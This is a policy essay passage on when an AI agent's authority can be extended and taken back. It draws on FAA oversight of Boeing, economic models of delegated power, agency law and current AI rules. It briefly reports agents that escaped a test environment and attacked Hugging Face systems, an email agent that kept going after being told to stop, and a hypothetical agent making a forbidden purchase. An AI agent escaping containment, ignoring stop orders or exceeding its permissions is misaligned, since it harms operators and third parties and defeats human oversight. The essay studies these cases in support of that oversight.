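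AI agents would put more strain on these arrangements, partly because they change so quickly. An aircraft engine keeps roughly the same design for years, long enough to accumulate 250,000 hours, and the FAA reviews important changes to it. When commenters on the 777 wanted easier rules for engines derived from older ones, the FAA replied that the industry had never agreed on how to tell a derivative engine from a new one. It therefore applied the same rules to both. There is no agreed way to tell a derivative AI model from a new one either. The FAA now offers a middle route, in which a new aircraft needs only 15,000 engine-hours if it also meets most of the design and testing requirements. An operator could similarly require a shorter record and a full set of tests for a new AI model.

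A company can also run many copies of the same agent. Aircraft and robotaxis share designs too, which is why one fault could restrict every 787 with a certain engine. But 1,000 copies of an agent running day and night would log 250,000 hours in less than 11 days, and those hours would cover only the conditions of those days. They might not include a month-end, a holiday or a change to an outside service. In aviation, airlines generally can't have the same mechanic do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit, so that a single mistake doesn't disable both. A company could similarly avoid updating all its agents at once, and keep its reviewing agents on a different version from the ones they review.

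An agent has no licence or career to lose, so the prospect of demotion probably won't deter it as it might a driver or a doctor. Airlines and Waymo lose money when a regulator restricts them, which gives them a reason to fix the cause. California's 2026 rules let police send notice of a driverless car's traffic violation to its manufacturer. Wikipedia makes a named person answer for everything a bot does. If a company promotes an agent without naming someone to answer for its mistakes, demotion will still limit the damage but won't give anyone a reason to prevent more mistakes.

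## Who may extend authority, and whether it can be withdrawn

If the company lets its coding agent deploy to production and later regrets it, someone can revoke that permission by changing a setting. By then, though, the engineers who used to release the software may have moved to other work, and customers may expect forty updates a day. The company may therefore leave the agent's authority in place even after losing confidence in it. Economists have studied a similar problem between managers and their staff.

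### Authority on loan

In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue that decision rights inside a company are loaned, not owned. A manager may let a subordinate choose projects but can always overrule the choice. Delegation is therefore a promise not to interfere, and the manager has reason to keep it only while:

gain from overruling once ≤ value of continued delegation

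The manager's calculation is much the same as the dishonest seller's. If delegation earns the company an extra $1,000 a week because the subordinate looks harder for good projects, a manager with a discount factor of 0.95 will overrule only proposals that would cost the company more than $19,000.

Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), in *Power dynamics in organizations*, show how lent authority can become permanent. In their model, the subordinate knows which projects are available and the manager doesn't. The manager gives the subordinate more say in later decisions for recommending the project that is best for the company, and less for recommending a personal favourite.

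Suppose the company's preferred project is worth 10 to the company and 6 to the subordinate, and the subordinate's preferred project is worth 6 to the company and 10 to the subordinate. The subordinate's project is always available, but the company's is available only half the time.

| How the company uses the subordinate | Company's average earnings per period |
|---|---|
| The subordinate recommends the company's preferred project whenever it is available | 8 |
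| The subordinate always picks the favourite | 6 |
| The company refuses the favourite and does nothing new when its own preferred project is unavailable | 5 |
| The company ignores the subordinate | 0 |

Honest recommendations are the most profitable for the company, but Li and colleagues prove that this arrangement always ends. The subordinate gives up something now for a reward that comes later, so the promised reward has to keep growing. If the promise is the average amount per period that the subordinate can expect from now on, and the discount factor is 0.9, each honest recommendation of the company's project changes it as follows:

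new promise − 6 = (old promise − 6) / 0.9

If the promise starts at 8, six such recommendations in a row raise it to about 9.8. A seventh would require a promise of 10.2, but complete freedom is worth only 10, so around that point the company has to make the subordinate's freedom permanent. A run of selfish recommendations leads to permanent restriction instead. In this example, the company earns 8 per period while the subordinate is building up power, and either 6 or 5 per period forever after.

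The company doesn't take the freedom back because the subordinate would then make no effort, and the company would earn nothing instead of 6. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) gives the example of the American retailer Sears. Its mail-order catalogue had once brought in a huge share of its revenue, and the catalogue division gained more power every year. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a lot of money, but the company's leaders could no longer overrule the division. This example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because a company can also keep a failing product out of habit or hope.

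### Whether the promise of power can motivate an agent

A promise of future freedom motivates someone who wants something different from the company, cares about getting it later and can withhold effort in the meantime. There is little reason to think today's agents meet all these conditions. The coding agent will presumably work as well the day after a demotion as the day before, and it may start its next session with no memory of what the operator promised. If so, the operator has little to gain from offering wider authority as a reward, and can withdraw it without much loss because the agent, unlike an entrenched subordinate, won't respond by working less.

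An agent that responded to a promise of more authority would be worrying to promote, since it might be behaving well only until it got it. Operators would do better not to train or instruct agents to value authority as a reward.

Li and colleagues' model applies more easily to the people around the agent than to the agent itself. A supplier that charges per action earns more when its customer widens the agent's authority, and it might put less work into supporting the product if the customer later cuts that authority. But the manager in the model rewards people with power because money isn't available. A company can pay its supplier for good service and decide the agent's permissions separately.

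A company can become dependent on an agent without promising anything. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check and deploy a release, forty releases a day take ten hours. If the company withdrew the agent's authority, it would immediately have more than one full-time job to fill. If nobody there still knew how to do the work, it would have to stop releasing software or leave the agent in charge. The company should therefore decide who would take over, and how many releases they could handle, before it extends the agent's authority.

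Withdrawing authority also doesn't remove an agent's ability to act. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by the research organisation METR, cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. Nobody had authorised it, so revoking a grant of authority could not have ended it, and somebody had to find the agents and cut off their access.

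### How the FAA took back Boeing's certificates

The FAA's history with Boeing is one of the clearest cases of a principal withdrawing authority from an organisation it depended on. An airline can't fly a new aircraft until it has an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA can delegate issuing these certificates to a unit inside the manufacturer.

| Date | Change in Boeing's authority |
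|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA stops Boeing from issuing certificates for the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. |
| 2022 | It does the same for the 787 because of problems with production quality. |
| 1 June 2025 | It renews Boeing's general delegation for three years. |
| 29 September 2025 | It lets Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks. |
| 20 July 2026 | It returns the job to Boeing for all aircraft of both types. |

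The FAA withdrew only the parts of Boeing's authority that worried it, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. Boeing kept its general delegation, which has an expiry date, while the FAA expanded and reduced the part in force. This is close to active authority under a ceiling, although the FAA decided each change separately instead of using a formula.

The FAA could take back the work of issuing certificates because its own inspectors were able to do it, but this left them less time to watch the aircraft being built. When it restored part of Boeing's authority, the FAA (2025) said that this would let more inspectors observe critical stages of assembly. Boeing had by then been without that authority for about six years for the 737 MAX and three for the 787.

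Boeing and the FAA certified aircraft from the same production lines in alternate weeks. This gave the FAA a useful comparison, because an improvement in the factory should have affected both sets of results. The FAA (2026) reports that findings on production quality over eight months were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. However, its announcement gives no numbers, and Boeing knew which weeks were its own. If serious defects were rare throughout, similar results would also be little help in judging which inspectors were more likely to catch one.

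The company with the coding agent could copy this method by having the agent and its engineers deploy in alternate weeks, then comparing the faults that customers experience. At 200 releases a week, each side would deploy about 3,400 in eight months. If the agent caused no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.09%, assuming the releases were independent. The engineers would also stay in practice, which would make it easier to withdraw the agent's authority later.

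Taking authority back doesn't fix whatever caused the concern. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. A final check can miss a fault that the finished product hides. An engineer who takes back the job of deploying an agent's code, but doesn't read the code, can miss faults in the same way.

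### What agency law lets a principal take back

The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as a buyer who orders goods for a shop. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises the American rules, and courts often follow it, though it isn't legislation. It treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense, so its rules apply to AI agents mostly by analogy.

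A principal can end an agent's actual authority at any time by telling the agent, whatever the two have agreed. If a company has promised to use someone as its buyer for a year, it can still withdraw the buyer's authority after a month, although it may have to pay for breaking the contract. A good record doesn't change this, so the law gives little support to the idea that an agent can earn a right to keep its authority.

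A *power given as security* is an exception, as it protects someone other than the person who granted it. A borrower might give a lender the power to sell a property if the loan isn't repaid. The borrower normally can't revoke this power, because the lender would then lose the protection. If the lender used software to carry out such sales, the borrower would be unable to stop it because of the lender's rights, not because of the software's reliability.

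The rule that a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it works better for people than for software. Summer Yue told her email agent three times to stop, and it kept going. For a revocation to work, the operator has to send it to the system that checks the agent's permissions, not only to the model.

Under agency law, an agent can also lose authority that nobody has revoked, if circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer agrees. In the earlier example of an engineer who cancels a release but forgets to revoke the receipt, a human assistant who knew of the cancellation would have no authority to continue, while software that checked only the receipt would let the release go ahead.

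A principal who revokes an agent's authority may still be bound by deals the agent makes with people outside the company. The agent can keep *apparent authority*, which is the power to bind the principal when the other party reasonably believes the agent is authorised because of something the principal said or did. Apparent authority doesn't end automatically when actual authority does. It lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorised.

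Suppose the company's agent orders computing capacity from a supplier forty times over six months, and the company pays for every order. On Monday the company withdraws the agent's authority but doesn't tell the supplier. On Tuesday the agent sends another order from the same email account, and the supplier fills it. If a court applied the rule by analogy, the company might have to pay, because its forty payments gave the supplier good reason to think the order was genuine.

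Here a track record does extend what an agent can do, but this benefits the supplier and gives the agent no claim against the company. The longer the agent has dealt with outsiders without trouble, the more people the company has to notify when it withdraws the agent's authority. The company could reduce this problem by agreeing with the supplier from the start that every order needs a current token, which the supplier must check. A supplier that skipped the check would find it harder to argue that it had relied reasonably on earlier orders.

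A token can still be valid for a purchase the user has forbidden. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using a token the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid token, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record of the task's limits and that the retailer check each purchase against it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol supplies some of this evidence, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss.

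*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought hard about making an agent do only what its principal wants, but much less about loyalty and the third parties an agent deals with. This criticism applies to most of the schemes for AI agents described so far, which specify when an agent's authority should shrink but usually not who else needs to be told.

### Current rules and commitments

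U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It would require large online platforms to let people use AI agents to shop, manage accounts and post on their behalf. As Luitel describes the bill, such an agent must have transparent, documented, limited and revocable authorisation from its user, and must generally keep real-time records of its actions. According to a summary of the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), an agent may not pass its authority on without the user's express, specific and revocable consent.

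Under the bill, an agent's authority comes from its user. Providers would also have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules. A provider with a bad record could therefore lose its access to the platforms, but a good record wouldn't replace the user's permission. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an authenticated agent does something unauthorised.

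The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop technical standards for delegating and revoking authority. NIST has already begun related work. According to Luitel, NIST asks in its draft concept paper of February 2026 how an agent can prove its authority, link that authority to a person and produce records that others can verify. The first stage covers agents working inside organisations, such as the coding agent, but not those from untrusted outside sources. NIST may later deal with public-facing agents, for which lingering apparent authority matters most.

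Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system's output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The amount of oversight depends partly on the system's autonomy and the risks of its use. An operator could still widen an agent's authority because of its record, but someone must be able to stop the agent even if that record is perfect.

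These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before they were due to start, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. An agent that maintains an ordinary web service would probably fall outside both groups.

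Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 in May. According to MDDI's government announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the outset, and define significant checkpoints where a person must give approval. Sato's draft similarly requires a person to approve every increase in an agent's authority, but Singapore's checkpoints can also cover individual actions.

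Singapore's regulator also warns that a good record can be dangerous. Computer Weekly quotes it as saying that people tend to "over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past". This warning is more about the people who supervise an agent than the agent itself. An engineer who has seen 500 clean sessions can become less alert in session 501, even when those sessions are good evidence of the agent's reliability. The May version of the regulator's framework added guidance on this bias and on controlling changes to agents, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

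Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closest to supporting earned authority, because it promises more autonomy as trust increases. But it treats giving AI systems high-stakes power that people can't take back as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. It also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems during the current period. The document concerns a developer's trust in its models, so it doesn't tell the operator of one coding agent how much 500 clean sessions should count.

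| Rule or commitment | Closest position | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Grant-only authority | Bill before a Senate committee, not law |
| NIST's concept paper | Grant-only authority | Draft that imposes no duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Allows all three, if a person can intervene | Binding law that doesn't yet apply |
| Singapore's framework | Fixed ceiling, with human checkpoints | Voluntary guidance |
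| Anthropic's constitution | Earned authority, with great caution about irrevocable power | Company policy that Anthropic can change |

Anthropic's commitment resembles the manager's promise in Li and colleagues' model, since both offer more freedom in the future. In the model, the company gets stuck because it eventually has to make that freedom permanent. Anthropic can avoid this as long as it keeps every increase in freedom reversible and neither it nor its customers become so dependent on Claude that they would no longer reverse one.
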